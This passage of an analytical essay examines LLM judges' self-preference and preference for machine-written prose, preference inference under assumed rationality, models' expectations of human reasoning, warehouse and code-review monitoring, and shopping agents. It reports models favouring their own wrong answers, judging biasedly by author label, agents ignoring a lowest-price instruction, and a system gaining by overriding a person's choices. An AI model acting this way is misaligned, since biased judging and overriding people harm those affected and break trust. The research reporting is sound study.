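This study agrees reasonably well with Żatuchin's, although its title is about self-preference and he found almost none. Both find a large gap between human and model prose, and a small or inconsistent one between models. In every comparison with a person, the judge itself had written the machine summary, so those comparisons can't show whether another model's summary would have done just as well. The comparisons between models do test this, and their results are mixed. Before any adjustment, GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek-V3's summaries to its own by 39 points. DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own by 12 to 15.5 points after adjustment for text features. When Xu and colleagues used their human readers as the standard of quality, none of the three models showed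 a significant preference for itself over the others. An applicant would probably get most of the benefit from any capable model, not just the one the employer uses.

Two remedies reduced the preference. An instruction to ignore whether a person or an AI had written the text cut GPT-4o's preference from 82 to 61 per cent and Llama's from 79 to 30. A majority vote among the judge and two small models with little preference of their own cut GPT-4o's to 30 per cent. Much of the second reduction may be noise. If the two small models chose at random, with even odds, the panel would choose the machine's summary with probability *p*/2 + 1/4, where *p* is the judge's own probability of choosing it, and the preference would halve, from 82 to 41 per cent. Random votes could therefore produce much of the improvement, but they would make an employer's shortlist somewhat worse.

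### Whether the judges are right

To find out whether machine-written text wins on its merits, researchers have to compare work of equal quality. The best-controlled attempts use tasks with right answers, but they compare models with each other rather than with people. They therefore test whether a model favours its own output when judging, and give only indirect evidence of how it treats human work.

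*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used mathematics, factual questions and programming to examine cases in which a model judged its own answer against another and exactly one of the two was correct. When Qwen2.5 72B favoured its own answer on mathematics, that answer was correct 97 per cent of the time. A strong model prefers its own answers largely because they are usually correct. But when Qwen's own answer was wrong, the model still preferred it in 86 per cent of cases.

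Models may seem to favour their own answers because a model that gets a sum wrong will find the wrong answer convincing, whoever gives it. This is a simpler explanation than vanity, and Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) tested it in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. If the judge preferred the substitute just as often, its error had nothing to do with authorship. On a set of general-knowledge questions, Qwen2.5 72B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 62 per cent of being the better choice. Only 19 points remained after the researchers subtracted the probability it gave to other models' mistakes. Over 37,448 comparisons, just 10.4 per cent of the apparent self-preference exceeded this baseline. The remaining self-preference is real but uneven, and the Qwen models show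 it most consistently.

When work has no right answer, it is hard to find pairs of equal quality. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score each response and averaged the two scores. They treated two responses as equal if their averages differed by no more than 0.25, the smallest step on the scale. According to Żatuchin's summary, eight of the 20 judges they tested on such pairs favoured themselves and nine did the opposite. This is good evidence that judges don't all prefer their own work. The method would be risky for comparing models with people, however. If GPT-5 and Gemini also favour model prose, a human text that they rate as equal to a model's may be better.

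In *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, Guey and Bougault (2026) offered models corrections to drafts the models had written, using a program rather than a model to verify that each correction was good. They compared how often the models accepted the corrections with how often a model that had not written the draft did. The difference was −5.1 percentage points, with an interval from −12.9 to +2.7, so they detected no preference among models for their own drafts but could not rule out a moderate one. When models rejected a good correction, 97 per cent of the stated reasons were that the model had caught a flaw.

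These results make it unlikely that the human copywriter lost to GPT-4 because the judges favored their own writing. They leave open how much of a strong model's preference for machine text over human text comes from quality. The human assistants' choices suggest that quality explains little of the preference for products and a fair amount for abstracts. Models might also choose products better than those assistants did, by responding to useful details that people skim past. Laurito and colleagues considered this in 2024 and thought a bias in the models was more likely. Their alternative would be more plausible if the models had been choosing between different products, but both descriptions were of the same product, so attention to detail could not lead to a better purchase.

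### Familiar prose

A better explanation may be that models like text they find predictable. Researchers measure this with perplexity. A language model reads a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives each token a probability based on what came before. For a text of *n* tokens with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ:

perplexity = exp(−(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*)

Perplexity is 2 if the model gives every token a probability of one half, and 50 if it gives every token a probability of one in fifty. A CV summary that begins "Results-driven professional with a proven track record" would have low perplexity, because most of it is easy for the model to predict. One that begins by describing the applicant's grandmother gutting fish in Grimsby would have a much higher perplexity.

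Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024) suggest in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* that this familiarity is the fundamental cause of self-preference. According to Żatuchin's summary of their results, judges give higher scores to low-perplexity text whoever wrote it. A model would then favour its own output only because that text is the most familiar to it. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025), a catalogue of ways model-based evaluation goes wrong, describes the same error as equating a text's quality with how likely the model was to write it.

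Familiarity could explain much of the models' shared taste. Language models learn from overlapping collections of text, so one model's prose is probably more predictable to another model than a person's is. But a model should find its own prose the most predictable of all and clearly favour it, and Żatuchin found at most a small preference of that kind. The differences in familiarity between models may be tiny compared with the difference between any model and a person, but he did not measure perplexity, so this is a guess. Style accounts for some of the effect. Żatuchin reports that *Beyond the Surface* (2025), which compares a judge's scores with those of a panel of other models, found that rewriting both answers in a single style cut self-preference by a third to a half. The paper also found self-preference in models that had only been through the first stage of training, on raw text,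 so later training to please users can't be the only source.

Studies agree less about whether the problem gets worse as models improve. *Beyond the Surface* found less self-preference in larger models. Chen and colleagues found that stronger models gave fewer wrong answers but stuck to them more often, and Xu and colleagues found that larger models marked down human CVs more heavily. The three studies measured different things, so all of them could be right, but it isn't safe to assume that the preference for machine prose will disappear by itself.

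If familiarity is the cause, the standard is machine-like in the sense that it rewards writing a model would predict, whether or not a model wrote it. A dull human writer could therefore do very well, while original writing would be penalised, even if it came from a model told to write strangely.

The remaining possible explanation is that a model recognises its own writing and favours it for that reason. Xu and colleagues think this contributes to their results, and an early experiment with three models found that those better at recognising their own summaries also favoured them more. But Żatuchin cites two later studies that found no consistent ability of this kind across ten models. Recognition would also explain only why GPT-4 favours its own product descriptions, whereas the main finding is that all five models favour them over a person's. An instruction to ignore authorship reduced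 the preference in CVs, but it also told the judges to focus on the quality of the content, which might have helped even if they couldn't tell who wrote each CV.

### What happens when the author has a label

So far the judges have had only the prose to go by. The preference can reverse when the text is labelled with its author. Both people and language models give a text lower marks in aesthetic judgements if they believe an AI wrote it, and the models lower their marks by more. The models probably learned this prejudice from the human writing they were trained on.

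Labels can also make a model favour itself. Chae and colleagues (2026), in an experiment Żatuchin describes, found that most of the self-preference disappeared after they controlled for the quality of the work and the severity of the judge. Telling a judge that a text was its own still shifted the score.

A model can even show this preference for the wrong name. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) describes word-association tests in which GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash matched positive and negative words with the names of AI models. Each normally favoured its own name. When the researchers gave each model a false identity, GPT-4o matched every positive word with Gemini and every negative one with GPT in three of four versions of the test. Gemini's preference for itself fell to about zero in the main test and reversed in most of the repeats. Because a single line of a prompt can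 shift the preference to a competitor, it has little to do with the prose that a model writes, and it is hard to see it as a settled view of who deserves what.

Style and labels therefore seem to pull in opposite directions, at least when the label just says "AI". One can add a term to the earlier formula, in which *Q* is quality and *R* is resemblance to machine work:

*S* = *aQ* + *bR* + *cL*

*L* is 1 if a label attributes the work to an AI and 0 otherwise. The product and CV experiments suggest that *b* is positive, and the aesthetic judgements suggest that *c* is negative. Because these results come from different tasks, they don't show which effect is larger. A proper test of both would show the same judges human and model texts of equal quality, each with a true label, a false label or no label.

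The negative label effect counts against the strong form of the hypothesis. If the models preferred machine prose because they were biased against people, telling them which author was human should make them rate that author's writing lower, but in aesthetic judgements they rate it higher. The preference seems to come more from how the models process text than from a bias against people, although it can still prevent an applicant from getting an interview.

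It also means that requiring applicants to disclose their use of AI might partly offset the advantage of using it. Without such a rule, an applicant's safest course is to let a model write the summary and not disclose it, which amounts to what Laurito and colleagues call a "gate tax" on everyone who would rather write their own. The applicants worst off are those whose own prose is falsely labeled as AI, perhaps because of a detector error, since they get neither the benefit of machine style nor credit for being human.

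## What happens when a system assumes people are rational

In the shopping and hiring experiments, people lost out because a model chose another text over theirs. They can also lose out when a system is meant to give them what they want. If it infers their wishes from their behaviour and assumes they reason almost perfectly, it will treat their mistakes as evidence of what they want.

### Reading a wish from a choice

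Researchers who infer preferences from behaviour often assume that people are "noisily rational", as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, explain. A noisily rational person usually picks the better option but sometimes slips. If *v* is what an option is worth to her, then:

*P*(option) ∝ exp(*β* × *v*(option))

The number *β* sets how reliably she picks the better option. At *β* = 0 she picks at random. If one of two options is worth 1 unit more to her than the other, she takes it 73 per cent of the time at *β* = 1 and 99 per cent of the time at *β* = 5. For two options *a* and *b*, the formula can be turned round to get from choices to values:

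*v*(*a*) − *v*(*b*) = ln(*P*(*a*) / *P*(*b*)) / *β*

Suppose an employer regularly offers to top up the pension of a worker called Ruth. She would like the money, but the form is long and she keeps putting it off, so nine times in ten the offer lapses and the system records that she declined. With *β* = 1, the system infers that she values declining about 2.2 units more than accepting, since ln(0.9 / 0.1) ≈ 2.2. It stops making the offer, and Ruth retires with less money because the system treated her inertia as a preference.

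Lowering *β* to allow for a more careless Ruth makes this worse. At *β* = 0.5 the same behaviour implies a gap of 4.4 units. No positive *β* reverses the conclusion, because the formula treats mistakes as random, and random mistakes never make the worse option the more common choice.

A designer could instead add a term *k* for the pull of doing nothing. With *β* = 1 again:

ln 9 = *v*(decline) − *v*(accept) + *k*

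If *k* is 3, the difference in value is about −0.8, so Ruth wants the top-up after all. The employer could test this by enrolling her automatically and letting her opt out. She will stay enrolled about 98 per cent of the time if *k* is 3, because inertia now helps keep her in the pension, but only 10 per cent of the time if *k* is 0.

### Why more behaviour does not settle it

That experiment would probably satisfy most employers, but it assumes that Ruth's wishes don't depend on which option is the default. If she values going along with whatever her employer suggests, she got what she wanted under both arrangements.

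Armstrong and Mindermann prove that this difficulty is general. They describe a person by two things: a reward function *R*, which contains what she wants, and a planner *p*, which turns her wants into behaviour and contains all her skill and all her errors. Her behaviour in every possible situation is her policy, *π*, so *p*(*R*) = *π*. An observer sees only *π*. For any *R* whatever, some planner produces exactly that *π*, so even complete knowledge of what a person would do leaves her wants open. All of these accounts fit Ruth's behaviour perfectly:

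- She wants to decline, and acts flawlessly on her wishes.
- She wants nothing, and would behave in the same way whatever she wanted.
- She hates declining, and reliably does whatever she hates most.
- She wants the top-up, and keeps putting off the form.

A scientist would normally choose the simplest account that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the account, and find that the absurd accounts are simpler. A program for any of the first three needs little more than a description of Ruth's behaviour. The sensible account also has to specify her biases, and human biases are intricate. In one experiment Armstrong and Mindermann cite, irrelevant numbers affected what people would pay for chocolate more than what they would pay for wine. Simplicity also can't distinguish a sensible account from its mirror image, in which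 the person wants the opposite of everything and plans perversely, because the mirror image adds only a couple of minus signs to the program.

The proof that any reward function fits is short and hard to dispute. The claim that the sensible account is more complex than the absurd ones is only a conjecture, and it depends on measuring complexity by length in a reasonable programming language.

People can tell each other's mistakes from their wishes, and they often agree on which is which. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they didn't learn from observation alone. They call these assumptions normative because they concern what counts as a reasonable want or a reasonable way to pursue it. In Ruth's case, one might assume that nobody values an unanswered letter for its own sake, or that what she says after seeing her projected pension counts for more than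 what she failed to do. Given a few such assumptions, a system might learn the rest from data. The assumptions are open to dispute, since judgements of what is rational vary between cultures and even within one person. But a designer who sets *β* = 1 and adds nothing also makes a normative assumption, that whatever people do most often is what they want.

The opposite assumption is also dangerous, because a system that treats too much of what people do as error has a reason to overrule them. Armstrong and Mindermann show that a system serving an imperfectly rational person's reward function can score higher by taking over her decisions. Ruth may not want the pension, perhaps because she is ill or supporting a brother, but a system sure that she had only put off joining would keep enrolling her.

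### What language models expect of people

A language model can overestimate how rational people are even if nobody has written the noisy-rationality formula into it. In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) asked five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, to predict which option a person would choose in 9,831 problems involving gambles. At least 15 people had answered each problem. A typical problem might offer 5 dollars for certain or a 50 per cent chance of 11. The gamble has the higher expected value, 0.5 × 11 = 5.50 dollars, but many people take the certain 5.

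When GPT-4o reasoned step by step before predicting people's choices, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with the rule "take the higher expected value", where 1 would be a perfect match. People's choices had a correlation of only 0.48 with that rule, and GPT-4o's predictions had a correlation of 0.61 with people's choices. Without step-by-step reasoning, its predictions were noisier and didn't match either the rule or people's choices very closely. In this experiment, more reasoning led the model to predict more rational behavior without making its predictions much more accurate.

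Two features of the design probably exaggerate the gap. The prompt said that the person was choosing "with the goal of maximizing the amount of dollars received", which is close to an instruction to calculate expected value. When the models reasoned step by step, they also gave a single answer per problem, which resembles a fixed rule more than a crowd that splits 60 to 40. But even when the researchers asked what percentage of people would choose each gamble, GPT-4o's estimates still had a correlation of 0.85 with the expected-value rule and only 0.58 with people's actual choices.

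The researchers also asked GPT-4o to predict the choices of a monkey. In the step-by-step condition, its predictions for the monkey correlated at 0.63 with people's actual choices, compared with 0.53 to 0.55 for its predictions about men and women of various ages. The model could evidently represent a less calculating chooser but did not do so when predicting people's choices.

"Rational" here means maximising expected money, which is a narrow standard. Someone who takes a certain 5 dollars over a gamble that pays more on average, because she needs the money for the bus, has made no mistake. A financial assistant that predicted she would gamble would be wrong about her, even if it made no judgement about her intelligence.

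The second half of the study makes the standard look less machine-like, because people also read each other's choices as deliberate, even though they choose erratically themselves. Liu and colleagues showed the models 47 choices between bags of sweets and asked how strongly each one suggested that the chooser liked a particular sweet. Picking a bag with one black sweet over a bag with four others is strong evidence of a taste for black ones, while picking the only bag on offer is no evidence. GPT-4o's ranking of the 47 choices had a correlation of 0.97 with people's ranking, which had a correlation of 0.98 with the rankings of two rational models. The models may well have learned this assumption from human writing, although the researchers suggest that editing also contributes, since it removes errors of logic from books and articles.

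All five models are now old. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) ran classic experiments on human bias across several generations of language models and found that more advanced models gave more human-like answers in tasks about preferences, but often rational ones in tasks about beliefs. They tested the models' own choices, not their predictions about people, but in the gambling study models made much the same choices for themselves as they predicted for others. If that still holds, newer models may predict people's reluctance to gamble better than GPT-4o did, but still predict that people will be good at probability.

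### Guessing what people will guess

In other experiments, the model can identify its opponents. Each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. If everyone picked at random, the average would be about 50 and the best guess about 33. If everyone worked that out and guessed 33, the best guess would be 22, then 15, and so on down to 0, the only number everyone can pick without anyone gaining by switching. A player's guess therefore shows how many steps of reasoning she expects from the others.

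Kim (2025), in *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*, gave this game to 28 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The prompts told them that they were playing against humans, against other AI models, or against "AI models like you". Each model played 50 times under each description, which makes 4,200 trials. Twenty-one of the models guessed clearly lower against AI opponents than against people:

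| Opponents | Median guess | Mean guess |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 20 | 19.0 |
| Other AI models | 0 | 5.4 |
| AI models "like you" | 0 | 3.7 |

The other seven, mostly older or smaller, showed no clear difference or an odd pattern. GPT-3.5's median was 50 whoever it faced.

Kim reads these results as evidence of self-awareness and as a ranking in which the model puts itself first, other AI systems next and humans last. All 21 models show a large gap between humans and AI systems, but the gap between other AI systems and "models like you" is small and appears in the medians of only eight. The smaller gap also has a simpler explanation. A player who learns that her opponents think as she does can predict them better, so she can be more confident that they will follow the reasoning down to 0, even if she doesn't believe she is cleverer than they are. And a model that changes its guess when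 the prompt describes different opponents shows that it can use information in the prompt, which is weak evidence of self-awareness. Kim also reports the wording inconsistently, because the results section describes the AI opponents as "advanced" and the printed prompts do not. If the models did see that word, it alone would have lowered their guesses.

Kim also writes that the models have "strong priors about human inferiority in strategic reasoning". The models did expect less of people than of machines, but their expectations of people were about right. A guess of 20 is correct when the average is about 30, and human averages are often at least that high. In a classic experiment with undergraduates, the average was 36.73, so the models slightly overestimated those students.

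*Strategizing with AI* (Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues, 2025) provides data for checking this against several groups. It took 16 versions of the game that researchers had already run with people, described the human opponents to five models, and had each model play 50 times. The table shows four versions with 18 players. The fourth column, which is not in the paper, gives the best guess *x* for a player who joins 17 people whose average guess is *m*, when the target is a fraction *f* of the overall average, so *x* = 17*fm* / (18 − *f*).

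| Opponents | Target fraction | People's average | Best guess | Average guesses of four models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undergraduates | 1/2 | 27.05 | 13.1 | 10.3 to 16.9 |
| Undergraduates | 2/3 | 36.73 | 24.0 | 9.8 to 21.2 |
| First-year economics students | 2/3 | 29.31 | 19.2 | 13.5 to 23.7 |
| Game theory conference audience | 2/3 | 18.98 | 12.4 | 2.7 to 7.4 |

The four models are GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The fifth, a small Llama model, guessed between 36 and 42 in all four versions.

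HSE University's *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists* reports that the models often lose because they play "too smart". The table supports this for the conference audience, whom all four models overrated, and for one group of undergraduates. In the other two rows, the models' guesses fall on both sides of the best one. Guessing lower than people do can be correct, because the winning number is always lower than the average. The university is describing the published version of the study, which included a newer Claude model, so its figures may differ. The prompt told each model that it belonged to the same group as its opponents and had the same intelligence and education, so in some cases the models may have been imitating a student rather than predicting what students would guess.

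The models' skill at the game also varies. In *Game-theory behaviour of large language models*, Lu (2025) found that agents reasoned at most one step ahead, less far than people did in earlier experiments.

None of this shows that a model values people less. A chess teacher can expect a pupil to miss a trap and still care how he gets on. People also predict how well machines will reason. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025), a laboratory experiment with cash prizes, people chose lower numbers against language models than against other people. Their choices don't show that they thought their own interests mattered less than a chatbot's. Expecting someone to reason poorly implies that she matters less morally only if moral standing depends on rationality, and the game doesn't require that assumption.

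Kim's more practical worry is that models that rate human reasoning poorly may discount what people tell them. That would be a problem, but the experiment didn't test for it. A researcher could test it by giving a model equally accurate advice from a person and from another model, and recording which advice it follows.

### A penalty without a judgement

A person can also lose money by being inconsistent, even when nobody has formed an opinion of her. Suppose she is choosing between three phone contracts. She prefers A to B for its better phone, B to C for its larger data allowance, and C to A because it is cheaper. Each preference is reasonable by itself, but together they form a cycle. If she holds A, she will pay a trader a fee of 1 to swap it for C, another 1 to swap C for B, and another 1 to swap B for A. She then has the contract she started with and is 3 poorer, and she loses another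 3 each time the cycle repeats.

Philosophers call this a money pump, and they usually present it as an argument that rational preferences can't be circular. It is less convincing as a prediction of what people would do. Most people would become suspicious when they were offered the first contract again, and could then refuse to trade or change their minds about the contracts. A pump works better when the offers are months apart and the fees are small. Software could look for circular preferences across millions of customers at little cost, which a human trader could not do.

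Of the four steps in the hypothesis, the money pump involves a standard (consistency), a way to apply it and a penalty, but not the lower valuation. The trader can profit from his customer's inconsistency without thinking less of her. Whether the trader is a human or a machine affects only the scale.

A system that assumed she was rational would be bad at exploiting her through trades. Suppose she picks contract A over B, B over C, and C over A, each nine times in ten. No set of values can satisfy all three preferences, so the best fit of the noisy-rationality formula gives the contracts equal value and treats her choices as coin tosses. That system would miss the cycle, but one that predicted her actual choices would detect it and could exploit it. A more accurate model of people protects them only if whoever runs it wants to protect them.

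### Learning how people really choose

One reply is that systems can learn how people actually choose. One method is to build known human failings into the model. Owain Evans and co-authors, whose work Armstrong and Mindermann discuss, inferred people's preferences together with their biases, including short-sighted planning and hyperbolic discounting. A hyperbolic discounter gives too much weight to the present, so she sincerely plans to fill in the form next week, then puts it off again when next week comes. A system that allowed for this could interpret Ruth's behaviour correctly, but its designer has to know which biases to include.

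Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) took another approach in *Centaur*, training a language model further on records of what people did in psychology experiments so that it could pick up human habits of choice without anyone listing them. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) objects that Centaur models behaviour without proposing any mechanism for how people think, and that it would probably fit any data with enough statistical regularity, including data unrelated to people.

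For many purposes that wouldn't matter. A system that has to predict whether Ruth will return a form needs only the right answer, and models trained on behaviour may give it. But newer tests suggest that these models have a different weakness from general-purpose ones. *BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compared 20 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on tasks drawn from economic games, personality surveys and research papers. General-purpose models predicted the average person better but made people too much alike. Models trained on behaviour kept more of the real variety but were often worse at predicting a particular individual. Further training on varied data improved both, so the trade-off may be temporary. Until developers fix it, someone with unusual habits has reason to worry that a general-purpose model may treat her as typical, even if it no longer assumes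 she is rational.

The criticism of Centaur matters more when the system has to decide what is good for Ruth. Armstrong and Mindermann's proof assumes an observer who predicts perfectly, so even a flawless Centaur could predict that she will let nine offers in ten lapse but could not determine whether to keep making them. Looking at the mechanism might help. They give the example of Alice, who calls a bet from Bob at poker. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter him and have judged from his confident manner that she will lose. She takes different steps to reach the same action, and someone who could read those steps might be able to tell which it was. But they would also have to know what each step meant to Alice, which is much harder with a brain than with a labelled computer program.

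The employer could also ask Ruth, which would be easier than reading her brain. Her answer would settle the matter for most people, but only because they already assume that what she says about her pension is better evidence than what she does about it.

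## Speed and consistency as standards in work and markets

Software can time a worker accurately and still disadvantage her by holding her to a pace or regularity that suits a machine better than a person. This is the weak form of the hypothesis, in which people choose the measure and software applies it. It already exists as algorithmic management, in which an employer uses software to assign work, monitor it and assess the workers. It is less clear how many of the measures are machine-like, because an employer can just as easily automate a standard that most people meet.

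### Amazon's scanners in France

A French case gives unusually exact thresholds. In December 2023 France's data protection authority, the CNIL, fined Amazon France Logistique, which runs Amazon's large warehouses in the country, 32 million euros. As CNIL's *Employee monitoring* (2024) explains, each worker carries a scanner and uses it whenever she stores, picks or packs an item. Every scan leaves a record, and software turns the records into indicators of quality, productivity and inactivity. The CNIL ruled three of them unlawful:

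- "Stow Machine Gun" signals an error when a worker scans an item less than 1.25 seconds after the one before.
- "Idle time" signals that a scanner has been inactive for ten minutes or more.
- "Latency under ten minutes" signals gaps of between one and ten minutes.

These were a small part of the system. Wolters Kluwer's *Minimised work surveillance exists under the GDPR* reports that there were 43 quality indicators and that a supervisor could look up a worker's latest error, the time of each scan, the number of items scanned in the past hour and any interruptions. The scanners could not fully track some tasks, such as moving bins or training a new colleague.

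The Stow Machine Gun indicator penalises people for scanning too fast, because Amazon reasoned that very quick scanning leads to mistakes. A gap of 1.25 seconds between scans, if sustained, would mean 2,880 scans an hour. A robot working at that speed would also trigger the indicator, so this is close to the opposite of a machine-like standard.

The two inactivity indicators are better candidates, since people need to use the toilet and stretch, and machines don't. Still, most people can probably avoid ten idle minutes outside their breaks, so that limit is strict but humanly possible. Hardly anyone could work all day without a one-minute gap.

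An idle-time limit also measures the length of each pause rather than a worker's total rest. Someone can rest for 54 minutes in six nine-minute pauses without triggering it, but a single 11-minute pause will trigger it. The latency indicator would catch the shorter pauses, but perhaps only at certain times of day. The CNIL describes it as covering any gap of one to ten minutes, whereas PPC Land's *France slashes Amazon's GDPR fine from €32M to €15M over warehouse monitoring*, a trade-press account of the later appeal, says that it covered scanner activity just before and after scheduled breaks. Both descriptions could be right if Amazon counted short gaps only around breaks. In that case, the indicator mainly caught people who stretched their breaks, as foremen had done long before scanners were introduced.

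The CNIL accepted that Amazon's business might justify the scanners and demanding targets. It objected to measuring interruptions so finely that a worker might have to justify any pause, and to checking storage work to the nearest second. It also objected to Amazon keeping all the data and indicators for 31 days, for every employee and temporary worker. The CNIL thought live data and weekly totals would have been enough to coach people, plan shifts and assess performance. Amazon said, according to SecurityWeek, that it measured idle time to find problems in the supply chain, not to control every movement.

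Amazon appealed, and in December 2025 France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, largely agreed with it about the indicators. ACA-Europe's *Aperçu des mois de décembre 2025 et janvier 2026* (2026), a digest of national rulings, reports that the court found them lawful under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) because they went no further than Amazon's legitimate interests required and did not intrude excessively on workers' privacy, health or safety. According to PPC Land, the court reasoned that the speed signal did not push anyone to work faster and that the idle signal ignored shorter pauses. But the court upheld the objection to storing everything for 31 days and set the fine at 15 million euros. The CNIL's decision therefore no longer supports the claim that such timers are illegal in France.

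The case shows that Amazon held workers to a standard for speed and idle time. The scores had consequences, because Amazon used scanner data in weekly appraisals, but the case doesn't show software dismissing anyone. The standard was plainly Amazon's own choice, since the company said after the CNIL's findings that it would switch off the speed signal and raise the idle-time limit from 10 minutes to 30, according to SecurityWeek.

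### A mandate to double output

Office workers now face similar pressure, measured by output instead of scans. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose chief technology officer told its engineers in June 2025 to double their productivity within twelve months by using AI. His measure was the number of merged pull requests per engineer per month. A pull request is a proposed code change, which a colleague normally reviews before the company merges it into the product.

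The records cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests, from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, and the company reached its target in the tenth month. The median change grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers don't seem to have inflated the count by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The share of activity outside office hours rose from 7 to 11 per cent, but longer hours were not the main reason for the increase in pull requests.

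Developers chose when to adopt the tools and how heavily to use them, so it is uncertain how much of this gain came from AI. He and colleagues compared each developer with her own earlier record and with her coworkers in the same month. Their main estimate is a gain of 46 per cent. They describe the company as close to an ideal case, with no limits on spending and many new projects. In code repositories created before 2022, the gain was about 12 per cent and could have been due to chance.

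By the end, the company labelled about 90 per cent of pull requests as AI-authored. Most people could therefore meet the target only with a machine's help. In this respect it resembles a reverse CAPTCHA, which also detects whether someone has software available, though everyone at this company did. He and colleagues mention that another company, the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, dismissed engineers who did not adopt the tools.

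The people reviewing this code did not speed up in the same way. The number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times.

| Share of pull requests with | From (%) | To (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89 | 68 |
| An automated AI review | about 19 | about 84 |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39 | about 21 |
| Human approval without comment | about 50 | about 50 |

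These figures look like a collapse in diligence, but a rough calculation suggests otherwise. If there were 3.1 times as many pull requests and the share with a written comment fell from 39 to 21 per cent, the number of commented reviews changed by a factor of:

3.1 × 21 / 39 ≈ 1.67

There were 1.5 times as many reviewers, so that comes to about 1.1 times as many each. The median reviewer likewise did about three commented reviews a month throughout, while her silent approvals roughly doubled. People kept reading carefully at about the same rate as before, and the company sent the rest of the work to software or accepted a quick approval.

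Quality did not obviously suffer. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat or fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-authored change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But He and colleagues warn that these measures miss slower damage, such as code that becomes hard to maintain. If the automated reviews are good enough, the human reviews may not have been worth the effort, and the company lost little by dropping some of them. If they are not, the company cannot easily find out, because its target counts writing changes but not reading them.

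The study shows pressure on slow, careful work but reports no penalty for the people who do it. After adjustment for author, month and size, AI-authored changes took about 20 per cent longer than other changes to go from first human review to merging. A manager who watched only the monthly count of changes would see a slow, careful reviewer as a delay.

Evidence from open-source software is mixed. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests combining human and AI work closed without an explicit review, and that those from people with little stake in the code got through faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that, across 224 organisations with AI projects, people reviewed AI pull requests less often than other pull requests, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared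 when the analysis weighted the figures by contributor, which suggests that a few very prolific accounts produced it.

### Buying agents and the first offer

A seller can lose a sale by being slow. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built mainly at Microsoft, in which AI agents shopped on behalf of customers and other AI agents sold on behalf of restaurants or building contractors. Each buying agent could search for businesses, exchange messages with them, receive offers and pay. Its instructions were to find a business that met all the customer's requirements at the lowest price.

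The researchers scored each purchase by what it was worth to the customer:

*U* = *V* × *F* − *P*

*V* is the value of having the need met, set at twice the average price of the items. *F* is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 if it misses any, and *P* is the price. For a meal that costs 20 dollars on average, *V* is 40. An agent that finds a suitable restaurant charging 18 earns its customer 22. If it compares more offers and finds the same meal for 15, it earns the customer 25. An agent that pays 15 for a meal without the outdoor table the customer asked for costs the customer 15.

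The agents took the first offer they received between 60 and 100 per cent of the time, depending on the model and the type of business, and rarely took the third. Bansal and colleagues put the advantage of replying first at 10 to 30 times, but in their mildest result the ratio was only 4.5, with GPT-4.1 taking the first contractor's offer in 60 per cent of cases and the third in 13.3 per cent. The timing of an offer affected the leading models' choices much more than the business's position in the search results, which made little difference.

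Taking the first offer saves time, and it is a reasonable choice if the offers are as alike as the three identical businesses in the search-order test. Other results suggest that haste can hurt customers. When the researchers showed the agents 100 search results instead of three, the customers' total gain fell by 4.3 per cent with GPT-4o and by 65.4 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suspect that longer lists lead agents to contact more unsuitable businesses and then accept an early, poor offer from one of them, but they did not test that explanation separately.

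For a seller, the effect is easier to calculate. Take a plumber who answers her own messages between jobs, usually within ten minutes, and who competes with two firms whose software answers in seconds. All three receive the same 300 enquiries a month and make equally good offers. If buying agents ignored the order of arrival, she would win about 100 jobs. Since she always replies third, she wins:

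300 × 0.133 ≈ 40

That is the mildest case in the experiment. With an agent that always takes the first offer, she wins none.

Suppose a plumber who answers enquiries between jobs takes ten minutes to reply and comes third, behind two competitors that use software. Replying in two minutes would not help her, because the penalty depends on her place in the queue and she would still be third. Her ten minutes would be competitive against two other plumbers who also answer between jobs, and becomes a failing only when software enters the market.

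She can't make up for slow replies with a lower price either, because an agent that has already paid someone else never considers her offer. If a fraction *w* of the agents wait for all three offers, she can win at most 300*w* jobs, however cheap or skilled she is. With *w* = 0.2, that is 60 jobs. She would presumably soon let software send her replies, but then all three firms would be competing over fractions of a second. Bansal and colleagues expect a race of this kind, in which businesses gain more from faster replies than from better work.

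This example doesn't fit the weak form neatly. Nobody told the agents to prefer early offers, and doing so conflicted with their instructions to find the lowest price. That preference belongs to the middle form, like the preference for model-written product descriptions. But people did choose a market in which an agent could pay as soon as one offer arrived. A designer could remove most of the advantage of responding early by holding all offers for an hour and releasing them together, although this would delay help for customers with emergencies such as a burst pipe.

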